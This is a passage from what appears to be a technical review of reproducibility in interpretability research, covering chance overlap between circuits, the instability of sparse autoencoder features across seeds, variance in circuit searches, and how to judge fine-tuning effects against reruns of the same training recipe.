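### Overlap by chance

Instead of comparing sizes, researchers often report how many components two circuits share. Such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated circuits would share. If two random sets have $k_1$ and $k_2$ heads out of $N$, the expected number in common is

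$$\frac{k_1 k_2}{N}$$

Many papers, including the one by Tigges and colleagues, report the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The table gives approximate chance levels for two circuits of equal size in a model with 144 heads.

| Heads in each circuit | Expected shared heads | Share of each circuit | Jaccard similarity |
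|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 1% | 1% |
| 26 | 4.7 | 18% | 10% |
| 72 | 36 | 50% | 33% |
| 120 | 100 | 83% | 71% |

An overlap of 50% is far above chance for two circuits of 26 heads, but it is exactly the overlap expected by chance for two circuits of 72 heads. For circuits that include most of the model, even an overlap of 80% is slightly below chance.

The overlap expected by chance is higher if both circuits are confined to the same layers. Two random sets of 12 heads share one head on average if drawn from the whole model, but four if drawn from the same three layers. A fairer baseline therefore uses random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the real circuits.

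A head keeps its number throughout training, so heads can be compared by number within one run, as Tigges and colleagues did across checkpoints. Between seeds, heads share numbers about as often as expected by chance. Each of the five siblings has one head in layer 8, and four have their other head in layer 10. That gives ten pairs of layer-8 heads and six pairs of layer-10 heads, each with a 1 in 12 chance of sharing a number, so about 1.3 matches are expected. There is one match, head 8.7 in seeds 81 and 777.

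The layers are more informative, but the strength of the evidence depends on the null model. In each sibling, one head is in layer 8 and the other is in layer 9 or 10. A random pair from the whole model has this arrangement 2.8% of the time, so the probability of seeing it in all five siblings by chance is about 1 in 60 million. That null model is too easy to reject, because the intervention acts at the last token and mostly finds heads late in the network. If the pairs were drawn at random from layers 7 to 11, the probability would be about 1 in 9,000, and for layers 8 to 10 it would be 1 in 50. All three figures also overstate the evidence, because nobody specified the pattern before seeing the results. The heads probably do tend to be in these layers across siblings, but how surprising that is depends on how much of it the architecture and the task already explain.

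Overlap between circuits from different seeds becomes meaningful once their heads have been matched by activations or attention patterns. The matching must not use the circuits, because a researcher who can pair heads within a layer however she likes can make any two circuits with the same number of heads in each layer overlap completely. She should first match the heads on ordinary text, then count how many heads in one circuit have their partner in the other, and compare that count with the counts from random pairings within each layer.

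## Rerunning the interpretability tool on a fixed model

When the circuits found in two retrained networks differ, part of the difference may come from the search procedure. Researchers can measure that part by repeating the procedure on a single network, because the weights stay the same and any disagreement comes from the tool or the data it was given. If a tool recovers only 75% of its own findings on one network, researchers should not expect it to find much more than 75% in common between two networks, even if they were exact copies.

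Sparse autoencoders are the clearest case, because they are themselves trained networks with their own seeds.

### What the autoencoder's seed decides

Let $h$ be a vector of activations from the network under study. The autoencoder computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ has one non-negative entry per feature, and most entries are zero. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines which activations switch a feature on, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training minimizes

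$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(z)$$

In the older ReLU type, $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and the penalty $\mathcal{L}$ is the sum of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. In the TopK type, $\sigma$ keeps only the $k$ largest entries, so it needs no penalty.

The seed sets the starting weights, and these influence which of the loss's many local minima training reaches. In the two main studies below, all the autoencoders for a given layer were trained on the same activations in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

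### Two matching rules

Features have no natural order, so researchers have to match them before comparing two dictionaries. One rule pairs every direction $a_i$ in the first dictionary with a different direction $b_{\pi(i)}$ in the second, choosing the pairing $\pi$ with the highest average cosine:

$$\max_\pi \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\cos\big(a_i, b_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

where $F$ is the number of features. The other rule is cheaper. It takes each feature separately and counts it as found again if

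$$\max_j \cos(a_i, b_j) \ge \theta$$

with $\theta$ usually set to 0.7. If the first dictionary has two near-copies of a feature and the second has only one, the cheaper rule counts both copies as found, while the one-to-one rule can count only one. In practice this rarely matters, and both main studies got almost the same results with either rule.

A cosine of 0.7 is probably well above chance, even though it allows an angle of about 46°. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions. In that many dimensions, the best match among 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.14. The true chance level is higher because real activations favour some directions over others.

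### How many features reappear

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied a strict version of the one-to-one rule. They matched features once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same counterpart in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two autoencoders with 32,768 features, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

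Adding seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of these unmatched features look meaningful. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicts its activity well (0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1). The feature paired with it in the other run responds to fragments of longer words. Features that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but someone who trains a single autoencoder will miss features that would have been easy to interpret.

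Paulo and Belrose found less overlap when the dictionary was larger or more features were active at once, and more overlap after longer training. ReLU autoencoders also overlapped more than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity, which helps explain why earlier results looked more reassuring. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, had found that ordinary ReLU autoencoders for GPT-2 small learned similar features from different seeds. Autoencoders they trained only to preserve the model's final output learned quite different features from each seed. The features became similar again when the autoencoders also had to preserve the activations of later layers, so adding requirements to the training objective seems to reduce variation between seeds.

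The largest experiment is by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at a time. For every feature in one autoencoder, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contain a match:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(a_i, b_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

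The average was about 0.75. Roughly 52% of the features were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the reruns, and 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. For the average to be 0.75, the remaining 38% must recur about 60% of the time, so the odds that such a feature counts as "shared" between two particular autoencoders are close to even.

The type of autoencoder makes a large difference. The JumpReLU type in this table learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

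| Type | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU autoencoders are by far the most repeatable, but they reconstruct the activations less well. Better repeatability doesn't always require worse reconstruction, though. JumpReLU can explain as much variance as TopK with a third as many unstable features, if allowed to use a few more features at once. Longer training doesn't eliminate unstable features. Their share in the main TopK set-up levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

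The 30% for Llama and the 75% for GPT-2 are compatible. Both are estimates of the share of one dictionary's features that also appear in another, but almost everything else about the measurements differs. The Llama dictionary is eight times as large, and larger dictionaries overlap less. Paulo and Belrose required the encoder weights to match too, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. The models and layers also differ, and in GPT-2 stability rises with depth. Applying both definitions of a match to the same pair of autoencoders would show how much of the gap comes from the definition.

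### Different directions in the same plane

A feature can fail to reappear even though the new dictionary captures the same information. Suppose a network stores the months as points on a circle, with January at 0°, February at 30° and so on. One autoencoder learns three directions in this plane, pointing to January, May and September. Another learns three pointing to March, July and November. The closest directions from the two dictionaries are 60° apart, a cosine of 0.5, so by the usual threshold the two dictionaries share no features.

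Yet both dictionaries span the whole plane, and either can build every month exactly from at most two features. February, for example, is

$$1.15\,a_{\text{Jan}} + 0.58\,a_{\text{May}} = 1.15\,b_{\text{Mar}} + 0.58\,b_{\text{Nov}}$$

January needs only one feature from the first dictionary but two from the second. If the training text mentioned January, May and September much more often than other months, the first dictionary would be sparser overall and most seeds would probably find it. If all months were equally common, neither dictionary would be better, and the seed would determine which one the tool finds. A researcher might label one of the first dictionary's features "winter" and one of the second's "spring". Both labels could describe their features well without showing that the network itself divides the year that way.

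Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 32 dimensions, where they knew the true features. Eighty features could point in any direction, and another 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders trained from different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

GPT-2 also showed signs of the same thing. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features accounted for the unstable features of other runs almost as well as for its own. A classifier trained on one run to recognize unstable features by their directions worked about equally well on another.

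The shared region in GPT-2, however, has many more dimensions than a plane. The unstable features have an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. Even a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture, on average, 59% of the squared length of any direction, so some agreement between runs is inevitable. There are also only about 1,600 unstable features, compared with 8,600 stable ones, and a smaller set of vectors tends to have a lower effective dimension anyway. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their artificial example shows how instability can arise, and that not every unstable feature in a real model need arise this way.

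### Whether the unstable features matter

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable features contribute by setting randomly chosen features to zero. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to the reconstruction, and to GPT-2's predictions when they fed the reconstruction back into the model.

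Stable and unstable features also have different kinds of automatic descriptions. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 could identify a feature's group from its description alone with 88% accuracy.

Losing the unstable features is mostly a minor problem for a general account of what a layer does. It could be a bigger problem for someone auditing a model for a rare behaviour. The masking test averages over random features and ordinary text, so a feature that matters a lot on only a few inputs would hardly affect the result. An auditor therefore has a reason to train several autoencoders and look at the features that appear in only some of them.

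### Remedies

Restricting which directions dictionaries learn can make them more repeatable. Archetypal autoencoders, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, anchor each direction to typical points in the data. In the months example, such a rule could break the tie between the two dictionaries.

Gerasimov and colleagues pool features from several runs. They drop near-duplicates, estimate how often each remaining feature reappears, and use the 16,384 most frequent ones as the starting point for a new autoencoder, which they train briefly. The resulting autoencoder explains almost as much variance as an ordinary one. Starting from the least frequent features gives a much worse result, and a random selection falls in between.

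Pooling requires training several autoencoders, and it discards rare features that may be interpretable. Further training also made some of the pooled features less repeatable again, apparently because the autoencoder can reconstruct activations better by moving features to directions that other seeds don't find. The pooled dictionary was also competitive with a standard one on interpretability benchmarks, but Chanin's repeated runs on a single fixed autoencoder showed that some of these benchmarks are too noisy to distinguish good dictionaries from mediocre ones.

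A shared starting point can also make features look more stable than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They therefore suspect that another group's success in matching features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 depended on this choice. Pooling raises the same concern, because two dictionaries that start from one pool would probably agree for that reason alone. The fair test is how often their features appear in autoencoders trained independently.

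### Repeating a circuit search

Some circuit searches have no random element, so repeating them with the same prompts and settings returns the same circuit. The variation comes from the choice of prompts and the researcher's decisions during the search.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. Take a connection $e$ between two components, a prompt $x$ and an altered prompt $x'$, for example one with different names. The effect of the connection is

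$$S_e(x, x') = Y\big(x, M_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big)$$

where $M_e$ is the signal that passes through the connection and $Y$ measures how strongly the model favours the right answer. The search averages this effect over many prompts and keeps the connections with the largest averages. Calculating it exactly takes separate runs of the model for every connection. Most researchers therefore use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the effects at once from gradients, or EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several steps between the two prompts.

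In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the error to about 10% of the mean, which is tolerable for estimating an effect but can still be too large for selecting which connections to keep. If two connections have true effects of 0.21 and 0.20, and there is room for only one, the search would keep the weaker one in more than a third of samples, assuming independent errors of 10%.

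Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts with replacement 100 times for three tasks and three models. Pairs of the resulting EAP-IG circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56, which for circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their connections. They tentatively propose requiring a similarity of at least 0.8 to call a circuit stable, or about 89% shared connections for circuits of equal size.

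New prompts from the same distribution gave a higher similarity, 0.79. This is odd, since new prompts should vary at least as much as redrawn ones. One possible reason is that a redrawn set contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them more than once. The figure of 0.56 may therefore exaggerate how much the circuit would change in a proper replication.

The researcher's settings can matter even more. On a task where the model must give a year later than the one in the prompt, one version of EAP-IG returned a circuit of 28 connections for an instruction-tuned Llama model with a billion parameters. Another version returned a circuit of ten, only three of which were among the 28. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so neither was clearly better. On the repeated-name task, seven versions of the method returned circuits of three to 12 connections,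 all of which disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits that fail this often are not plausible explanations of the model, so the differences between them reveal little about how it does the task.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two possible causes of unstable circuits. The estimate may be noisy, which more prompts or a better method would help fix. Or several circuits may explain the behaviour equally well, so that no amount of data would single one out. Their experiments measure the instability but don't establish its cause.

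### Many circuits for one task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue for the second cause. They also study GPT-2 on the repeated-name task, but with a search that learns an on-off switch for each of about 32,500 connections. The connections that stay on must do the task with everything else set to zero. They then repeat the search with a penalty for reusing connections that an earlier search selected.

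This produced two circuits, A with 1,158 connections and B with 1,289. Both solve the task 100% of the time, and they share only 96 connections. That is still about twice the roughly 46 that two random sets of these sizes would share, even though the search was designed to avoid overlap.

In another experiment, Chen, Jin and colleagues dropped the penalty and ran 20 searches that differed only in their random starting values. The resulting circuits averaged 987 connections and 99.95% accuracy. Only 20 connections appeared in every circuit, while 6,560 appeared in at least one. They conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core.

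The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. Requiring a connection to appear in all 20 circuits is a strict test, because a connection with a 90% chance of appearing in each circuit would pass only 12% of the time. Twenty random sets of this size would cover about 15,000 connections, and almost certainly no connection would appear in all 20. The real searches evidently draw on a much smaller pool, in which each connection appears in three circuits on average. So the circuits vary a great deal, but the set of connections that tend to appear in them is far from arbitrary.

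Chen, Jin and colleagues also think that the alternative circuits are all active in the intact model, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. One of their controls fits poorly with this. When they switched off circuit A and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, although 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 connections were still in place. Either B depends heavily on the few connections it shares with A, or it works only when the rest of the network is switched off. Tuning 32,500 switches for accuracy is a form of training, and it may assemble a circuit that can do the task but that the intact network doesn't use.

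They found something like a core, a chain of three connections that reaches 86.7% accuracy on its own. Removing any one of the three from the full model makes almost no difference, but removing any two lowers accuracy to about 31%. When the search could not use any of the three, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. It passed that threshold only when they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched for a separate circuit for each order. *Interpretability in the Wild* treated these prompts as one task, and defining the task more narrowly can lead to a different circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes related work in which different sentence templates for this task gave different circuits, which fell into families.

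Repeatability also depends on the search objective. With another method, edge pruning, circuits from different seeds had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.34 when they had to reproduce the model's whole output distribution, but as low as 0.06 when they only had to get the task right. Similarly, Braun and colleagues found that the looser objective gave less repeatable results with autoencoders. A researcher who wants a repeatable circuit could start by requiring it to reproduce more of the model's behaviour.

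### Voting over many searches

*Certified Circuits* presents a way to make almost any circuit search repeatable. The procedure deletes each example with some probability $p$, runs the search on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the final circuit only if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the searches. With 99.9% confidence, these decisions would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to

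$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

examples. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the guarantee covers a single change. With $p = 0.99$, it covers 59, but each search then sees only about 1% of the data, so the method needs a large dataset.

The paper tests 40 seeds on a single image classifier with fixed weights, not on 40 retrained models. It compares circuits for 100 ImageNet classes, and the seed only determines which images the procedure deletes in each of its 1,000 rounds. Circuits from two runs had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.973, and even the least stable classes stayed above 0.95. This agreement is expected because a component's share of 1,000 votes has a standard error of only about 0.7 percentage points near the 95% threshold. The test confirms that 1,000 rounds are enough, but it provides no evidence about what a retrained classifier would contain.

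Voting determines which circuit a given method reports, but that repeatable circuit need not be the only one that works. For the repeated-name task, the certified circuit contains 12.9% of GPT-2's connections, or about 4,200. An ordinary EAP-IG circuit needed 30% to reach the same accuracy. But Chen, Jin and colleagues found many circuits that also solve the task with about a quarter as many connections as the certified one.

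### Random heads as controls

Results also vary with the choice of random control heads, as the Pythia 1B example from *Spectral Probe-Circuits* showed. In that example, the model has to continue a pattern of random tokens that occurred earlier in the text. Removing the 11 heads that attend most selectively to the earlier pattern reduces the model's accuracy to zero, but removing the first random set of 11 heads from the same layers appeared to make the model nine times better. The table compares the first random set with eight more for each of three models.

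| Model | Nothing removed | First random draw | Mean of eight more draws | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65% to 28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75% to 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85% to 15.60% |

Even the average of eight draws depends heavily on one of them. Without the draw that gave 28.30%, the other seven Pythia results average about 5%, close to the intact model's score. A researcher who had drawn only the set that gave 0.65% might have concluded that random heads matter almost as much as the supposed circuit. Follow-up experiments on the first set did not show which heads caused the improvement.

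*Spectral Probe-Circuits* recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one draw enough otherwise. But a misleading draw can look ordinary. If most random sets do serious damage and the first does none, the researcher sees the result she hoped for and has no reason to draw again. Each extra draw requires no training, only another run over the test prompts, so it makes sense to use several every time.

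## Effects of fine-tuning measured against reruns

Researchers usually study the effects of fine-tuning by comparing a base model with one fine-tuned descendant and attributing every difference they find to fine-tuning, a practice called model diffing. Chen and colleagues cite comparisons of Google's Gemma-2-2B with its chat version, and of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained to reason at length. Each fine-tuned model comes from a single run, so such a comparison can't distinguish effects that recur across runs of the same recipe from those specific to one run.

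*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a Qwen model whose fine-tuning made it give harmful advice. Two automatic diffing methods found the harmful advice, but the reported differences also included more repetitive text. The paper calls such differences real but regards them as side effects of fine-tuning. It's unclear whether a second fine-tuning run would have produced the same side effects.

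Some papers include a weak null test. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) applies its diffing method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and finds no false differences. But two fine-tuning runs are never identical, so this test can't show how large a difference must be to exceed the variation between runs.

### Swapped pronouns in 25 BERTs

The gender-bias study by Sellam and colleagues used a better design. They trained each of the 25 MultiBERTs for another 50,000 steps on text with swapped pronouns, so every treated model has an untreated counterpart with the same seed.

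To measure gender bias, they trained a small classifier on top of each frozen BERT to identify whom a pronoun refers to. They tested it on 720 sentences about 60 occupations, scored how strongly it associated each occupation with one gender, and correlated the 60 scores with US employment statistics. They trained five classifiers per BERT because training the classifier also depends on a random seed.

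The treatment lowered bias by 0.16 on average, which is less than the difference between two of the untreated models. Seeds 0 and 1 differed by 0.20, even after averaging over 25 classifiers each. That pair is an unusually bad case, because seed 1 stood out among the five seeds examined this way. Across all 25 seeds, the standard deviation was 0.11. If treated models varied as much as untreated ones, comparing a treated model with an untreated one from a different seed would make the treatment appear to increase bias about 15% of the time.

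A single matched pair would usually have shown the correct direction of the effect, since the correlation fell for most seeds, but it couldn't have shown how common the exceptions are or how large the average effect is. Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 BERTs from scratch on the swapped text. Their average correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.26 after the shorter treatment. These models have no matched counterparts, and the difference was not clear (p = 0.13). With one checkpoint of each kind, researchers could easily have reported a benefit from using the swapped text from the start.

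### Counting the links that change

Chen and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a model's internals. Their main treatment was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 29 steps on 900 examples of software function calls, using LoRA to train a number of weights equal to 0.37% of the model's total.

1. Run a model on 500 excerpts of general text and record its internal state at the last token, in layers 14 and 22.
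2. Convert each state into at most 50 active features, using sparse autoencoders trained on the base model.
3. For each excerpt, multiply the activation of every active layer-14 feature by that of every active layer-22 feature. This gives up to 2,500 products, of which the 2,000 largest are kept.
4. Average each pair's products over all the excerpts, counting missing products as zero. The result is the weight of the link between the two features.
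5. Keep the 10,000 links with the largest weights.

These links form the model's co-activation graph. If $E(M)$ is the set of links for model $M$, the displacement between two models is

$$D(M, M') = 1 - \frac{|E(M) \cap E(M')|}{|E(M) \cup E(M')|}$$

If each graph has 300 links that the other lacks, they share 9,700 of the 10,300 distinct links, and the displacement is 0.058. Every model uses the base model's features, so features don't have to be matched between models. A link shows only that two features tend to be active together, not that one influences the other.

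### Three treatments and their reruns

Chen and colleagues also tested direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). DPO trains the model to favour the better of two answers. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

| Treatment | Displacement between reruns | Displacement from the base model | Runs outside the band |
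|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

All rows except the second are for Qwen3-1.7B. Each band comes from four runs, or five for GRPO. The first row also includes an earlier SFT run that isn't part of the band.

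The SFT effect is clear on both models. With the later set of 20 SFT runs, the band widened only to 0.030–0.039, still well below the smallest displacement from the base. Training all the weights moved the model much further from the base than LoRA did, to 0.31 or more, and the reruns were 0.095 to 0.126 apart. Those reruns differ more from one another than the LoRA models differ from the base, so a band measured for one training recipe can be badly wrong for another.

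The DPO results are inconclusive. The runs are so close to the edge of the band that whether they count as outside depends on the third decimal place. All the DPO runs also used the same data order, so their band doesn't include variation from that source. None of the four new 29-step runs with shuffled data fell outside the band.

The difference between SFT and DPO is much clearer. After 29 steps, every SFT run was much further from the base model than any DPO run. But SFT used ten times DPO's learning rate and different data, so the difference can't be attributed to the training objective alone.

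GRPO's effect falls within its band, which mixes runs of different lengths and includes one with a modified reward. This mix probably widens the band and makes an effect harder to detect. GRPO certainly improved the model, because accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling questions rose from 53% to about 89%. SFT raised it to only 64%, an improvement that could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on function calls but displacement on general text, so they don't conclude that reinforcement learning changes behaviour without changing the internals. They also measured displacement on function-calling prompts, but there the spread between reruns was about 25 times as large, and even SFT didn't stand out.

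### The same weights on different GPUs

At first, the DPO effect seemed to grow with training. No runs fell outside the band at 12 steps, two did at 29 and all four did at 60. Chen and colleagues then discovered that they had built the base model's graph on one type of GPU and the DPO graphs on others.

Rebuilding a graph on the same type of GPU gave exactly the same links. Rebuilding it on a newer type with the same weights shifted the graph by 0.030 to 0.037, about as much as changing the seed. This is probably because the chips round numbers differently, which reorders links close to the 10,000 cutoff. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the graphs on one type of GPU, got the counts in the table and withdrew the claim about growth.

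If rounding alone can displace the graph by 0.03, other small disturbances probably can too. The measure may mostly pick up reshuffling near the cutoff, which would roughly fit DPO's average displacement of 0.033 after 12 steps and 0.034 after 60. Much of the seed band might then also reflect reshuffling rather than differences in what the runs learned. To check that DPO moved the graph at all, Chen and colleagues required a displacement larger than the width of the SFT band, about 0.005, but changing the GPU would also meet that requirement.

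Every SFT run was outside the band on all four of the other measures, two of which compare the layer-22 activations directly, without an autoencoder. Of the four 29-step DPO runs, between zero and three were outside the band, depending on the measure.

### A pattern already in the base model

Rerunning fine-tuning doesn't expose every false claim about its effects. In the graph of one GRPO model, the top 1% of active layer-22 features received 42.9% of the link weight. Randomly reassigning the weights among the links gives about 33%, so the concentration is far above chance. A researcher who examined only this model could have attributed this concentration to reinforcement learning. Further GRPO runs would have appeared to confirm that claim, because the link weight is about equally concentrated in all of them.

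The base model's figure is 42.7%. Random reassignment tests whether the concentration is above chance, but testing whether fine-tuning caused it requires a comparison with the base model. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute only the change from the base model to fine-tuning, and compare that change with the variation between runs.

### Whether the displaced features do new work

A displacement outside the band shows that SFT changed which features are active together, but the computation may still be the same. Chen and colleagues found 138 links that the base model and all the GRPO models keep but the SFT model loses. Of these, 86 lead to a single layer-22 feature that responds to numbers, white space and markup. Many of the weakened links start from features for boilerplate text, so SFT may have made the model less sensitive to boilerplate.

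Removing the layer-14 features raised the activation of that layer-22 feature by 4.9% in the base model and 5.7% in the SFT model, so their causal influence was no weaker after SFT, even though the links had weakened. The features also suppressed the layer-22 feature, which link weights can't show because they are always positive.

The main causal test was larger, and Chen and colleagues fixed its rules in advance. They took the layer-14 features that gained links under SFT and lost none, called $G$ here, and those that lost links and gained none, called $L$. They replaced each set's activations with values from another text and measured $\Delta$, the resulting change in the model's next-token probabilities. Then they computed

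$$J = \big[\Delta(\text{SFT}, G) - \Delta(\text{SFT}, L)\big] - \big[\Delta(\text{base}, G) - \Delta(\text{base}, L)\big]$$

If SFT had given the features in $G$ new functions, disrupting them should do more damage in the SFT model than in the base model, relative to $L$, and $J$ should be positive.

With 10,000 links and 4,816 new texts, disrupting the features in $G$ in the SFT model had 12 times the average effect of disrupting similar random features, or 3.5 times by the median. But $J$ was −0.016 with 10,000 links and −0.027 with 5,000, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. These negative values are small, about 5% of the effect of disrupting $G$. With 2,000 links, the features in $L$ mattered less than random ones even in the base model, so the test failed a condition set in advance. The features in $G$ already mattered about as much before SFT, and Chen and colleagues stopped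 describing the change as "rewiring".

They also replaced the trained autoencoder with random directions, and SFT stood out about as clearly as before. The learned features are therefore needed to describe the change but not to detect it. They tried only one set of random directions and scored it against the GRPO band.

The evidence is still narrow. Apart from the 20-run SFT experiment, each treatment has only four or five runs. Only SFT was repeated on a second model, and all the training data came from one function-calling dataset. Chen and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset leaves distinctive traces in activations. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removes these traces. The SFT effect may be a trace of this kind.

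Larger training pipelines have no reruns to compare against. Chen and colleagues also measured the public Tulu 3 models, which start from Llama-3.1-8B. SFT displaced the graph by 0.33, DPO by a further 0.20, and two versions of the reinforcement-learning stage by 0.04 and 0.09. Those two versions are 0.10 apart, but they used different algorithms, so they aren't reruns of each other. There is only one SFT model and one DPO model.

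### Evidence from weights and test scores

Chen and colleagues know of no other study that compares reinforcement learning's effects on a model's internals with the variation between training runs. Some related studies repeat fine-tuning with new seeds, but they examine changes in the weights or in test scores.

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured how concentrated the change in a model's weights is. For a weight change $\Delta W$, the stable rank is

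$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2^2}$$

The ratio is the total squared size of the change divided by the part in its strongest direction, so a low value means that a few directions dominate. The table gives average values for Qwen2.5-0.5B as a share of the maximum.

| Training | Stable rank |
|---|---|
| SFT on instructions | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.093 |
| Python code | 0.094 |
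| Wikipedia text with the words shuffled | 0.042 |
| DPO | 0.053 |
| DPO with half the preferences swapped at random | 0.055 |
| Random noise | 0.436 |

Repeating a run with a new seed and new data changed the average by no more than about 0.001, so the measure is very repeatable. All the treatments are far from random noise. Yet training on instructions had much the same effect as training on Wikipedia, and training on real preferences had an effect like that of training on preferences that teach nothing. A seed band can show that fine-tuning had an effect, but showing that the content of the training data caused it requires a placebo. Chen and colleagues did not train one. Running SFT for 29 steps on unrelated text would show how much of the displacement is specific to function calls.

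*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning and preference training often leave more than 70% of a model's weights unchanged. In two runs with different seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. This overlap is consistent with the GRPO result, because directly comparing the changes in two runs can reveal a shared effect that a seed band would miss.

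The overlap may instead come from rounding. The models store weights in a 16-bit format that rounds away very small changes. When Altaf first trained models with weights in this format, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. The format is finer near zero, so small weights can change by smaller amounts. Two runs from the same base model start with the same small weights, so their changes could overlap even if the runs learned different things. A placebo run would help test this too.

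Studies of test scores agree that fine-tuning needs to be repeated. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points between seeds on chrF++, which scores generated text by its overlap with a reference. It concludes that a difference of about one point between single runs can't be interpreted. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* admits to having compared its treatments against zero, as if a rerun would return exactly the same score.

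## Whether a claim about a model needs evidence from other seeds

A reviewer can reasonably ask for a short fine-tuning run to be repeated with other seeds, because this takes little compute. Repeating pretraining takes far more, and researchers disagree about which claims require it. Much of the disagreement comes from how claims are worded, because a paper can examine one set of weights and present its conclusion as a fact about language models in general.

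### From one model to language models in general

Trott compares interpretability with cognitive science, where researchers study samples of people to learn about human minds in general. Those samples have long overrepresented English speakers from Western, industrialized countries. Interpretability has a worse version of this problem, since the sample is often a single model and nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would look like. Trott defines a model by its architecture, starting weights and training data. A new seed leaves the architecture and the text collection unchanged, so it is about the mildest test of generality. If a finding fails that test, there is little reason to expect it in a model with a different design.

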